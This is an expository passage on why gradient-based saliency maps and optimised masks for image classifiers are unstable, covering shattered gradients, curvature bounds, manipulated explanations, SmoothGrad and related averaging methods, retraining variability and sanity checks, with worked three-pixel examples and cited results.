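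Counting paths can explain why the derivatives of a deep ReLU network at two inputs are almost uncorrelated. The derivative is a sum over all paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every ReLU on it is active. Suppose each of two inputs activates half of the ReLUs in every layer, and a quarter are active for both. Then half of the ReLUs active for one input are also active for the other. Over L layers, the two inputs share only 1 in 2^L of their active paths, and the correlation between the two derivatives is also 1/2^L. With ten layers, this is about 0.001.

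Residual networks such as ResNet50 add each block's input to its output, so there is always a path around the block's ReLUs. In the simplest version, the correlation falls as (3/4)^L, to about 0.06 after ten layers. With batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, it falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L. Accordingly, the derivatives of a 50-layer residual network still had visible structure in the experiments.

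This analysis applies to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. It explains how depth can produce noisy gradients, but not how noisy a particular trained classifier's map will be. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) studied trained networks in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. Using three image collections, they trained networks that differed only in how sharply their ReLUs bent. On average, the gradient maps became grainier as the units got closer to ordinary ReLUs. At least part of the graininess therefore comes from the trained function, not from an error in computing its gradient.

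### A limit set by curvature

How much can a map change if the output stays the same? Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, answer this with geometry. The images that give a class the same output form a surface, much as the places at one height form a contour line on a hiking map. The gradient is at right angles to this surface, just as the steepest way uphill is at right angles to the contour line. Moving along the surface keeps the output constant, and the gradient turns only as fast as the surface bends. This gives the bound

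‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(x, x′)

where n is the gradient divided by its length, d is the distance between the two images along the surface, and λ_max is the largest curvature in that neighbourhood. A circle is the easiest case to check. If its radius is 0.1, its curvature is 1/0.1 = 10. Moving 0.05 along it should then change the direction by at most 10 · 0.05 = 0.5, and the actual change is 0.495.

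Dombrowski and colleagues prove the bound for networks that use softplus instead of ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

Softplus is a ReLU with a rounded corner, and a larger β makes the corner sharper. The curvature is at most β · C, where C depends on the network's weights. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and β · C goes to infinity, so the bound doesn't limit the curvature of a ReLU network.

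In the three-pixel example, brightening pixel 1 from 0.49 to 0.51 while darkening pixel 3 by 0.02 leaves the output unchanged. The input moves only about 0.03 along the surface, but the normalised gradient jumps from (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) to (0, 0, 1). With softplus (β = 10) in place of the ReLU, the derivatives for pixels 1 and 2 fall only from 0.525 to 0.475.

The bound is an upper limit, so a real map may change much less. It can also be looser than it looks, because two images that look the same may be much farther apart along a strongly curved surface than in a straight line. A follow-up, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020), no longer requires the output to stay exactly constant. It bounds the change in the gradient by the length of the path between the images times the largest size of the Hessian. The Hessian is the table of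 second derivatives, which describe how each pixel's derivative changes when any pixel changes.

### Small changes to real pictures

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, had already found that maps of real photographs are sensitive to random noise. They moved every pixel value in 512 ImageNet pictures up or down at random by 8 brightness levels, then compared the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after. On average, less than 30% of these pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for maps made with plain gradients, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. The overlap expected by chance was about 2%. The overall shape of the maps did not change much, so this result matters more to someone who relies on individual pixels than to someone who only looks at the general area.

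Deliberate changes of the same size altered the maps more. In a picture of a trailer truck, such changes could make all three methods highlight a cloud above the truck without changing the label. Integrated gradients maps were the hardest to alter, as one might expect from a method that averages gradients.

Dombrowski and colleagues went further in 2019 and showed that someone can alter a picture to produce almost any map they choose. In one example, a barely visible change gave a picture of a dog the map of a picture of a cat. This worked for plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, and for three methods with modified backpropagation rules (guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution). They tested 100 pictures per method on VGG16, a 16-layer classifier. Every picture kept its classification, and the median change in the network's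 outputs was around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

Such small changes are enough partly because an image has so many pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a model that passes one weighted sum through a curved function. If every input value changes by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by ε times the total of the absolute weights. With 150,000 inputs, weights of 0.01 and changes of 0.01, the sum rises by 15. In so simple a model, the same change would also alter the prediction, but in deeper networks the map can change without the prediction changing. For 1,000 small photographs, the researchers compared the direction that changed the map fastest with the one that changed the class score fastest, and the two tended to be nearly at right angles. Unrelated directions usually are in so many dimensions, so there are many ways to change the map with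 little effect on the score.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient method is working as it should when the maps differ. A gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at one particular image, and it does so correctly both before and after the change. The maps differ because that sensitivity differs. In the three-pixel example, slightly brightening pixel 1 raises the output at 0.49 but not at 0.51.

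It is a mistake to read either map as a list of the evidence behind the classification, because that evidence can hardly have changed if two almost identical pictures get almost identical outputs. A doctor who used such a map to choose where to take a biopsy could be misled even if every derivative in it was correct. For methods like guided backpropagation, whose scores are not derivatives, a change in the map need not even correspond to a change in the network's sensitivity.

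### Masks that change on a rerun

Recomputing a gradient map for the same image and model gives the same result, but an optimised mask can change because it also depends on a search. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much these masks change, using Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method on 1,735 ImageNet images.

Bansal and colleagues argue that Fong and Vedaldi's starting circle biases the search towards one type of mask, and note that people often start from a random mask instead. The search can then end at a different local optimum for each seed. When they changed only the seed for ResNet50, the average structural similarity between masks was 0.72, where 1 means identical. The supplement to *SAM* also reports how much results varied between seeds for the same picture. The insertion score averaged 0.62, with a typical standard deviation of 0.06, and the error in locating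 the object averaged 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

The stopping time can noticeably change the mask because the search may never settle. Bansal and colleagues tried stopping after 10, 150 and 450 steps as well as the usual 300. For a picture of a studio couch, the quantity the search was meant to minimise kept fluctuating and peaked at around step 100. The mask looked stable at steps 209, 379 and 409 but noisy at steps 289, 309, 319 and 449.

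Changing the blur radius changes the baseline image, and so changes which mask is best, even for a perfect optimiser. Bansal and colleagues compared radii of 5, 10 and 30 pixels and found that ResNet50's masks became noisier and more scattered as the radius grew.

The penalty weights also change which mask is best, as they did in the three-pixel deletion game. Bansal and colleagues did not vary these weights, so we cannot learn from their results how large the effect is in real networks.

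They did compare the other settings by their effect on the average insertion score over all the pictures. Changing the number of steps spread this average 74 times as widely as changing the seed, and changing the blur radius spread it 16.6 times as widely. The seed can still matter for a single picture, because its effects go in different directions for different pictures and largely cancel in an average over 1,735 of them. Stopping too early probably shifts the scores of most pictures the same way. The runs of only 10 steps may also account for much of the figure of 74. For explaining one picture, the variation between seeds for that picture is more useful than these averages.

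Sliding-patch maps depend heavily on the size of the patch, even though the method involves no search or randomness. Bansal and colleagues drew a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a black background. Patches 5, 17 and 29 pixels wide produced blank maps, because the network still recognised the ball with a small piece missing. For a ball 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. The maps differ because each correctly records the effect of covering a different amount of the image.

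Different seeds can give different masks even though the model's behaviour is the same, either because a search got stuck or because the picture has several good masks. In the three-pixel preservation game, for example, a search may return (1, 0, 1) on one run and (0, 1, 1) on another, and both are correct. Comparing the final values of the objective helps to tell the two cases apart. If one run ended with a clearly worse value, it got stuck. If the values are about equal, the picture probably has several good masks.

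### Training for steadier gradients

If sharp bends in the function cause the instability, one remedy is to train networks whose functions bend less. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) did this by replacing ReLU with softplus, using weight decay (which pushes the weights towards zero during training) and penalising the size of the Hessian. They tested small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by adding noise that barely affected the output. The correlation between the gradient maps with and without noise was 0.32 for an ordinary network and 0.73 for a network trained with all three measures. For integrated gradients, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.82.

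Moderate amounts of each measure did little or no harm to accuracy, and moderate weight decay improved it. Accuracy fell when any of the three was too strong. Penalising the Hessian also requires extra backward passes, although random sampling avoids computing it in full.

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, measure curvature as the size of the Hessian divided by the size of the gradient. Without this division, multiplying a network's output by ten would appear to make it ten times more curved. Their networks learn how sharp each softplus should be, with a penalty on sharpness, and also limit how much each layer can magnify its input. They compared several kinds of training for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100:

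| Training | Curvature | Accuracy | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 271 | 77.4% | about 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 70 | 77.4% | about 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 70 | 77.3% | about 160 |
| Low-curvature network with a gradient penalty | 25 | 77.3% | about 350 |
| Adversarial training | 64 | 77.0% | about 500 |

Networks with the gradient penalty had gradients about ten times as stable under noise as standard networks did. But softplus with weight decay, the method from Dombrowski and colleagues, reduced curvature as much as the purpose-built network did, with no extra training time. These experiments covered only convolutional networks, and Srinivas and colleagues leave out the self-attention layers that transformers use.

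Adversarial training, the last row of the table, trains a network on images altered within a set limit to make its errors as large as possible. The cost in accuracy is small in this table, where the alterations were very weak. The stronger version that Bansal and colleagues tested on ImageNet gave much steadier masks but cost about 18 to 19 percentage points of accuracy:

| Network | Mask similarity between seeds | Accuracy |
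|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.74 | 68.9% |
| GoogLeNet, adversarially trained | 0.96 | 50.9% |
| ResNet50 | 0.72 | 75.6% |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 0.95 | 56.3% |

On the studio couch image, the mask search settled within about ten steps for the adversarially trained ResNet50. So the stability of a mask search depends partly on the model, even though the randomness comes from the method. The advantage did not extend to sliding patches, possibly because adversarial training prepares a network for small changes to many pixels but not for large missing regions.

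Adversarial training can also make maps less stable by one measure. In March 2026, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi confirmed in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* that adding noise to an image changed gradient maps less after adversarial training. However, relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the logits, got worse. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the measure rose from 11.03 to 13.12, where lower is better. One possible reason is that adversarial training holds the logits steadier, so even a smaller change in the map can be large in comparison.

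As a remedy, they blur the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training. After the first block of layers, a small added module blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. On Fashion-MNIST this brought the score down to 11.77, still worse than the 11.03 for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference (2.54, against 2.55 without the blur and 2.33 for ordinary training). Accuracy fell most on ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, from 96.3% with ordinary training to 70.8% with adversarial training and 66.6% with blurring as well.

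Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students to rate maps from the three kinds of network on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On a five-point scale, trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 for those with blurring. The ordinary networks were about 10 percentage points more accurate on both datasets, so tidier maps evidently made people more willing to trust less accurate networks.

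Another option, which takes less compute, is to raise the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, argue that large steps steer training away from sharply curved solutions. In their tests, this made gradient maps steadier with almost no extra compute, while explicit curvature penalties made training about four times slower. Raising the learning rate often failed to help maps drawn from a transformer's attention weights, which describe how strongly each part of the image draws on the others, and sometimes made those maps less stable. It is also unclear how much vision transformers would benefit from smoother units, since they already use a smooth alternative to ReLU.

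All of these methods produce a new model, and the steadier map explains that model. A hospital that needs to explain a classifier already in use gains little from a map of its replacement. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) instead swapped ReLU for softplus only while computing the map, which takes a single backward pass and largely undid their manipulations. But the resulting map describes a smoothed network, not the one in use, and Mehrpanah and colleagues (2025) call the difference the "explanation gap". For the all-white three-pixel image, softplus with β = 1 changes the gradient from (0, 0, 0.5) to about (0.27, 0.27, 0.5). The new map is wrong about how the real classifier responds to small changes, because slightly darkening pixel 1 or pixel 2 has no effect. But it shows which pixels contribute to the output better than the exact gradient does.

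## Averaging over repeated runs

Replacing ReLU with softplus makes a map steadier by changing the network. A more common remedy is to average many maps without changing the activation function. The meaning of the average depends on where the maps come from. Averaging over noisy copies of an image shows how one network behaves around that image. Averaging over restarts of a mask search shows which masks the search can find. Averaging over networks retrained from new random starts shows what a given design tends to learn from the data, but no longer explains any one network.

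### Noisy copies of one image

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that much of the speckle in gradient maps comes from derivatives that fluctuate over tiny distances. They moved a picture gradually towards a copy with noise too faint to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed a lot along the way. Their remedy is to average the gradient over noisy copies:

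SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k)

Here n is the number of copies, and ε_k is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each pixel of each copy. Smilkov and colleagues recommend setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. The same averaging also works with other methods, such as integrated gradients.

They chose these settings by eye, because they had no correct maps to compare with. In a random sample of 200 pictures, SmoothGrad consistently looked more coherent than plain or integrated gradients, and it helped most when the object stood against a uniform background. They admit that the maps might look sharper for some other reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

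In the three-pixel example, averaging removes the jump at the kink. With pixel 2 at 0.50, brightening pixel 1 from 0.49 to 0.51 made its derivative drop from 1 to 0. With noise of 0.15, its SmoothGrad value falls only from 0.52 to 0.48. With 50 copies, each value has a sampling error of about 0.07, which is larger than this difference of 0.04, so anyone comparing two images should use the same 50 noise patterns for both.

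### Why the order of averaging and taking absolute values matters

The signed average is the exact gradient of a different function. Let f_σ(x) be the average output of the model over all noisy copies of x, which amounts to a blurred version of the model. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

∇f_σ(x) = average of ∇f(x + ε)

SmoothGrad estimates the expected gradient by averaging over a limited number of noisy copies of the input, so its result changes with the random seed. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) therefore uses separate symbols for this sample average and the expected value, which doesn't depend on the seed.

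For a single ReLU, blurring the model is the same as replacing the ReLU with softplus. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that if g(x) = ReLU(w·x), averaging its gradient over noise from a certain bell-shaped distribution gives exactly the gradient of a softplus version with sharpness β/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The noise distribution is close to a Gaussian with standard deviation 1.7/β. In the three-pixel example, softplus with sharpness 1 gave pixel 1 a derivative of 0.27 for the all-white image. The matching Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 per pixel, gives 0.28.

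The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, though Dombrowski and colleagues found that the two kinds of map look similar there too. SmoothGrad also undid their manipulated maps as the noise increased, and was about as hard to attack directly as softplus smoothing. However, it needs a forward and backward pass for every noisy copy, while softplus smoothing needs only one of each.

Taking absolute values before averaging gives a different result from averaging the signed gradients. For example, the modified classifier from the section on masks subtracts |x1 − x2| from the output. For a white image, this extra term has a slope of −1 for pixel 1 when noise makes that pixel brighter than pixel 2, and +1 when noise makes it darker. These slopes cancel in the signed average, leaving 0.08 at σ = 0.5, all of it from the original classifier. The average of the absolute values is 1.0, which correctly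 shows that the output is sensitive to pixel 1 in almost every noisy copy, but not that brightening the pixel has hardly any effect on average.

An average of absolute gradient values is generally not the gradient of any function. For ReLU(x1 − x2), for example, the average gives both pixels the same score p, the probability that pixel 1 is brighter than pixel 2 after adding noise. Brightening pixel 2 lowers pixel 1's score, while brightening pixel 1 raises pixel 2's score. These two effects would have to be equal if the scores were the gradient of a smooth function.

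Taking the absolute value after averaging is only a display choice. Smilkov and colleagues found that it made ImageNet maps clearer. They suggest this is because an object, such as a ball, can be darker or lighter than its background, which reverses the sign of the derivatives. They also cap values at about the 99th percentile, since a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

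### The noise level decides what the map shows

For the all-white three-pixel image, pixel 1 has a derivative of 1 in a noisy copy if x1 + x2 is below 1, and 0 otherwise. Its SmoothGrad value is therefore the chance that noise brings the sum from 2 to below 1:

| Noise σ | SmoothGrad value of pixel 1 | Standard error with 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
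| 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

At a noise level of 0.15, in the middle of the recommended range, only about one copy in 800,000 falls outside the saturated region. Taking more copies would only confirm that the value is almost zero. Raising the noise increases the value, but even at 1.0, where the noise is as large as the whole range from black to white, the pixel gets less than half of the 0.5 that integrated gradients assign to it.

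Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, compare the noise level to a filter. One can think of the model's output as a sum of waves of different lengths. Taking the gradient strengthens short waves, because a short wave is steeper than a long one of the same height, and averaging over noise weakens them. For a wave of height A and length L, the steepest slope is 2πA/L without noise and (2πA/L) · e^(−2π²σ²/L²) with it. Suppose that pixel 1 affects the output through a fine ripple of height 0.01 and length 0.05, and pixel 2 through a broad wave of height 0.2 and length 2:

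| At the steepest point | Pixel 1 (fine ripple) | Pixel 2 (broad wave) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope without noise | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| Average slope, σ = 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Average slope, σ = 1 | 0.00 | below 0.01 |
| Square root of average squared slope, σ = 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.57 |

The plain gradient ranks pixel 1 higher, although the ripple cannot change the output by more than 0.02. Moderate noise reverses the ranking, and heavy noise hides both pixels. People who adjust the noise until the map looks right are therefore choosing the scale at which they see the network's behaviour, and two maps of the same network can contradict each other just because they used different amounts of noise.

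Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer to average squared gradients, partly because signed ones can cancel out. They derive a similar filter formula for squared gradients, but it can't hold in general. In the last row, the ripple still has the larger value when the slopes are squared before averaging, because its upward and downward slopes no longer cancel. This also weakens their method for choosing an "optimal" noise level, which relies on the formula.

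Noise can also push pixel values out of range. Adding Gaussian noise to a white pixel makes it brighter than white half the time, so nearly every noisy copy of a photograph with white areas contains out-of-range values. In *AdaptGrad*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) trace some of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such samples and propose adapting the sampling to reduce that noise.

### How many copies are enough

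The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a number that is always sufficient:

m = (range of the scores)² · ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

With m copies, the average is within t of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ. Pixel 1's derivative lies between 0 and 1, so keeping the error to at most 0.1 with 95% probability requires 185 copies. If the derivatives of all 50,176 pixels in a photograph had the same range, the same guarantee for all of them at once would require about 730 copies. These counts are conservative because the formula uses only the range. At σ = 0.5, pixel 1 needs only about 28 copies.

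The range of a real network's gradients depends on its weights and may be very large. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the layers in proportion to each input's contribution. Binder and colleagues show that for some versions of this method, the bound on the range of the resulting scores doesn't depend on the size of the weights.

Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, introduce SmoothDiff, which avoids sampling whole gradients. It breaks the expected gradient down across the network and smooths only the nonlinear units that make it erratic. They report that it is more than a hundred times faster than SmoothGrad. This solves the problem of sampling error, but the user still has to choose the noise level.

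Blurring the finished map takes even less computation, because it averages over neighbouring pixels instead of over noisy inputs. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compared blurring with SmoothGrad on grids of several pictures, where a good map should highlight the picture that shows the class in question. Blurring located the right picture significantly better in most cases. But it also spreads scores onto neighbouring pixels that may not matter.

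### What smoothing gains and loses

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, first posted in November 2024, prove bounds on both sides of the trade-off. Their stability error measures how much the map can change when one training example is replaced and the network retrained. The bound for SmoothGrad is the bound for plain gradients multiplied by

(K/σ)^(1/(βc + 1))

where K depends on the weights, β here is the smoothness of the training loss, and c sets the size of the training steps. They summarise this as an improvement by a factor of 1/σ, but the exponent is below 1. If βc = 1, doubling the noise reduces the bound by a factor of only 1.4.

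The fidelity error is the distance between the smoothed map and the original. Its bound is proportional to σ · √m, where m is now the number of input values, so the bound doubles when the noise doubles. This result holds only for smooth units, because just past a ReLU's kink, even very faint noise changes the average derivative by almost half of the jump.

"Fidelity" here means closeness to the plain gradient, not to how much each pixel actually contributes to the output. In the three-pixel example, noise of 0.5 changes the map from (0, 0, 0.5) to (0.08, 0.08, 0.5). This counts as a fidelity error of 0.11, even though the new map is closer to the pixels' actual contributions. The original map is still better for finding the effect of a tiny change to the input.

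Ye and Farnia tested stability by training two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet pictures. Smoothing with 15% noise raised the structural similarity of the networks' gradient maps from 0.163 to 0.227. It also doubled the overlap between their top 500 pixels, measured as shared pixels divided by all pixels in either set, from 0.061 to 0.122. Even then, the maps shared only about 110 of their top 500 pixels, up from fewer than 60.

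### Features that move between runs

Averaging pixel by pixel works well if noise changes a feature's brightness from map to map, but badly if noise moves the feature. Max-pooling can cause such moves because it sends the whole derivative to the position of the largest value. If two neighbouring values are 0.50 and 0.48, a little noise can reverse their order and shift the derivative to the other position.

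In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (April 2026), Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues used a weather model for France to map how the rain forecast for Paris depended on the east–west wind high in the atmosphere. Adding noise of up to 40% of the wind's range increased the forecast error by less than 1%, but moved the centre of the map by an average of 10 to 15 km, or four to six grid cells. When the model ran five steps ahead, using each forecast as the input for the next, the shift reached about 115 km.

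The WassersteinGrad method takes the absolute values of each noisy map and scales them to add up to 1. It then looks for the map whose values would take the least total effort to move into the arrangements of all the others, where effort grows with the square of the distance moved. If one map has a single spike at position 10 and another has one at position 14, the ordinary average has two half-height spikes, at 10 and 14, while the WassersteinGrad map has one full-height spike at 12.

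When the input changed slightly, the spatial pattern of WassersteinGrad's maps changed about 21 times less than that of SmoothGrad's, by one measure. The evidence that the maps are more faithful is weaker. On a test that removes the highlighted parts of the input, the five-step score was 0.762 for WassersteinGrad and 0.757 for SmoothGrad, with standard errors of 0.016 and 0.017. WassersteinGrad also took about twice as long to run, and the experiments covered only one weather model.

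A position in the middle makes sense if every noisy map shows the same feature slightly displaced. If noise instead makes the model switch between two separate features, such as two dogs on opposite sides of a picture, the method could highlight the empty grass between them. Looking at some of the individual maps before using the method can show which is happening. The method also discards the signs of the derivatives, although a second version recovers them by multiplying the result by the original gradient.

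### Steadier maps without extra copies

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose making a single run less sensitive to erratic gradients. Like integrated gradients, their method (ERIG) follows the path from the baseline image to the input. At each step it divides the change in output among the pixels according to the weights

w_i = e^(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j e^(g_j²/τ)

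where g_i is the derivative for pixel i and τ is a "temperature". A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, so a sudden spike in one derivative has little effect. The weights add up to 1, so the scores still add up to the total change in output. Myana and colleagues use τ = 3 for most networks. Applying SmoothGrad to a 200-step path with 50 noisy copies takes 10,000 gradient computations, whereas ERIG takes 200.

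They compared the methods on several networks. These are the results for ResNet101, where IDGI is an earlier method whose weights are proportional to the squared derivatives. The last column divides the relative change in the map by the relative change in the image, for the worst of 50 small random changes:

| Method | Insertion score (higher is better) | Overlap with the object (higher is better) | Relative instability (lower is better) |
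|---|---|---|---|
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.162 | 1.1 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.021 | 18.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.078 | 30.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.183 | 0.129 | 102.3 |

SmoothGrad had the lowest insertion score on all six networks in the main ImageNet comparison, although its maps overlapped with the objects fairly well. So a map can overlap with an object and still rank the pixels poorly by their effect on the output. SmoothGrad's maps were also highly unstable in this comparison, which may partly be sampling error if each map used fresh noise.

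ERIG's stability comes with distorted pixel scores, which the insertion score can't detect because it uses only the pixels' ranking. Suppose the three-pixel image has a fourth pixel that the classifier ignores. With τ = 3, ERIG gives this pixel 0.32, almost as much as the 0.35 it gives pixel 3, whereas integrated gradients correctly gives it zero. At a very high temperature, every pixel would get the same score for every image, and the map would be perfectly even but useless. Myana and colleagues themselves warn that low noise and high stability don't guarantee a faithful map.

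### Restarts of a mask search

Restarting a mask search only helps if everything except the random start stays the same. If the blur or the area penalty changed between runs, the average would combine solutions to different optimisation problems. The next step is to discard runs that got stuck at a clearly worse objective value. For the remaining masks, one can report the mean and standard deviation at every pixel, along with the number of runs. With the spread between seeds that Bansal and colleagues found, an image's insertion score averaged over ten restarts would have a standard error of about 0.02.

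The mean mask is a good summary if the runs found roughly the same region with slightly different edges, but it can be a bad one if they found different solutions. Suppose five of ten preservation searches for the three-pixel image return (1, 0, 1) and the other five return (0, 1, 1). The mean is (0.5, 0.5, 1), and the standard deviations are (0.5, 0.5, 0). Each mask keeps pixel 3 and one of the other two, but the mean seems to indicate that pixels 1 and 2 each matter half as much as pixel 3. Five masks of (1, 1, 1) and five of (0, 0, 1) would have the same mean and standard deviations, so these numbers cannot show that pixels 1 and 2 are alternatives.

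The mean mask may not preserve the classifier's output. Suppose we replace the classifier's first term with max(x1, x2), which gives the same output for every image made only of black and white pixels. Each of the original masks still preserves the full output of 1.5, but the mean mask turns pixels 1 and 2 grey, which lowers the output to 1.0. Rounding the mean doesn't solve the problem. If 0.5 counts as "keep", the rounded mask keeps all three pixels, which is more than necessary, and if it counts as "remove", only pixel 3 is left and the output falls to 0.5.

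It is therefore better to group the masks by how much they overlap and show one real mask from each group, along with the share of runs that fall in that group. The mask that overlaps most with the others in its group is a suitable choice, and running the network on the covered image confirms that it works. The shares reflect the search more than the model. If 80% of the runs keep the left dog, the starting masks may just lead there more often, even though keeping only the right dog would work equally well.

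### Networks retrained from new random starts

Woerl and colleagues asked how much of a map depends on the randomness of training. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they trained 30 networks that differed only in their initial weights and the random order of the training pictures. They then computed maps of the same pictures for all 30 networks and divided the size of the average map by the size of the standard deviations:

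signal-to-noise ratio = ‖mean map‖ / ‖standard deviation map‖

A value below 1 means the differences between networks are larger than what they have in common. The table gives the range over three architectures (VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet101). SHAP approximates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions for altered copies of the picture.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
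|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.44–0.56 | 0.44–0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.61–0.74 | 0.58–0.73 |
| SmoothGrad on integrated gradients | 0.63–0.88 | 0.47–0.72 |
| SHAP | 0.25–0.37 | 0.33–0.42 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.45–0.63 | 0.59–0.98 |
| LIME | 0.61–0.83 | 0.92–1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.61–1.11 | 0.75–1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.82–1.59 | 1.37–3.17 |

Even 30 maps of pure noise would score about 0.18, because their average would not be exactly zero. SHAP's lowest score of 0.25 is not far above that. Adding SmoothGrad to integrated gradients made little difference and sometimes lowered the ratio. This makes sense because input noise smooths each network's map separately and cannot remove what that network happened to learn.

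Grad-CAM at the top layer was the only method with a ratio clearly above 1, except with VGG19 on CIFAR-10, where its ratio was 0.82. Its ratios are probably inflated, because Grad-CAM normally sets negative values to zero, and positive numbers have a sizeable mean even when they are random. Woerl and colleagues got a similar ranking of methods with structural similarity, but that measure also gives higher scores to coarse, blocky maps. Ye and Farnia's experiment with two ResNet50 networks found a structural similarity of 0.872 for Grad-CAM, but an overlap of only 0.110 for its top 500 pixels.

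The 30 ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNette all had accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, so the variation didn't come from a few bad networks. Well-classified pictures did not have steadier maps either. A slower training method raised the ratio for gradients from 0.59 to only 0.79. In another comparison, giving every network the same initial weights raised it from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the training pictures must account for much of the variation.

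To study the effect of architecture, Woerl and colleagues trained 20 small networks per design on Fashion-MNIST. Adding layers lowered the ratio. Adding filters to each layer raised it, roughly with the square root of their number, as expected if a wide layer averages over many paths. The largest drop came from introducing ReLUs or max-pooling into a linear network. Replacing ReLU with softplus in VGG19 did not noticeably help. Smooth activations like softplus can make one network's map less sensitive to small changes in the image, but two networks that use them can still learn different functions.

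Averaging the maps of n networks reduces the noise by a factor of √n. With 30 networks, the signal-to-noise ratio improves about 5.5-fold, from 0.59 to about 3.2 for ResNet18 gradients on ImageNette. With 50 networks, it improves about 7-fold. All those networks have to be trained, so this method takes far more computation than any other kind of averaging discussed here.

The averaged map no longer explains any single network. Suppose that pixels 1 and 2 are equally bright in every training image. One network might learn min(2·x1, 1) + 0.5·x3 and another min(2·x2, 1) + 0.5·x3, and their outputs would be identical on all such images. For an image with both pixels at 0.4, their gradients are (2, 0, 0.5) and (0, 2, 0.5), and the average is (1, 1, 0.5). Each gradient map is correct for its own network, but the average gives pixels 1 and 2 equal importance even though each network uses only one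 of them.

If the maps are gradients of logits, their average is exactly the map of a combined model that averages the networks' logits. This average would suit a hospital that runs all 30 networks together as one classifier, but it could mislead a hospital that uses only one network, because it might hide a shortcut that only that network had learned.

Averaging over networks makes more sense for people who want to learn about the data, as Woerl and colleagues do. In the example, it reveals that pixels 1 and 2 carry the same information, which neither network's map shows. But it removes only the effects of random training choices. If every network of a given design has the same blind spot, or the training pictures share a misleading pattern, the average map will show it more clearly. Woerl and colleagues did not study masks in detail, though a first experiment with iGOS++ suggested that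 its masks vary less between retrained networks.

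## Testing whether a map depends on what the model learned

Averaging can make a map steadier, but a steady map may not depend on the model. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, draws the same outline of a picture every time without using a model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared such outlines with the maps from several saliency methods and found that some of the maps were strikingly similar to the outlines. Looking at a map is therefore a poor way to judge whether it depends on the model. They proposed two tests that destroy what a network has learned and measure how much its maps change.

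### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test starts with maps from a trained network. The tester replaces the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers and remakes the maps for the same pictures and classes. The tester then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no learned weights are left, comparing the new maps with the originals at every stage. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 stages for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST. They got similar results when they randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact.

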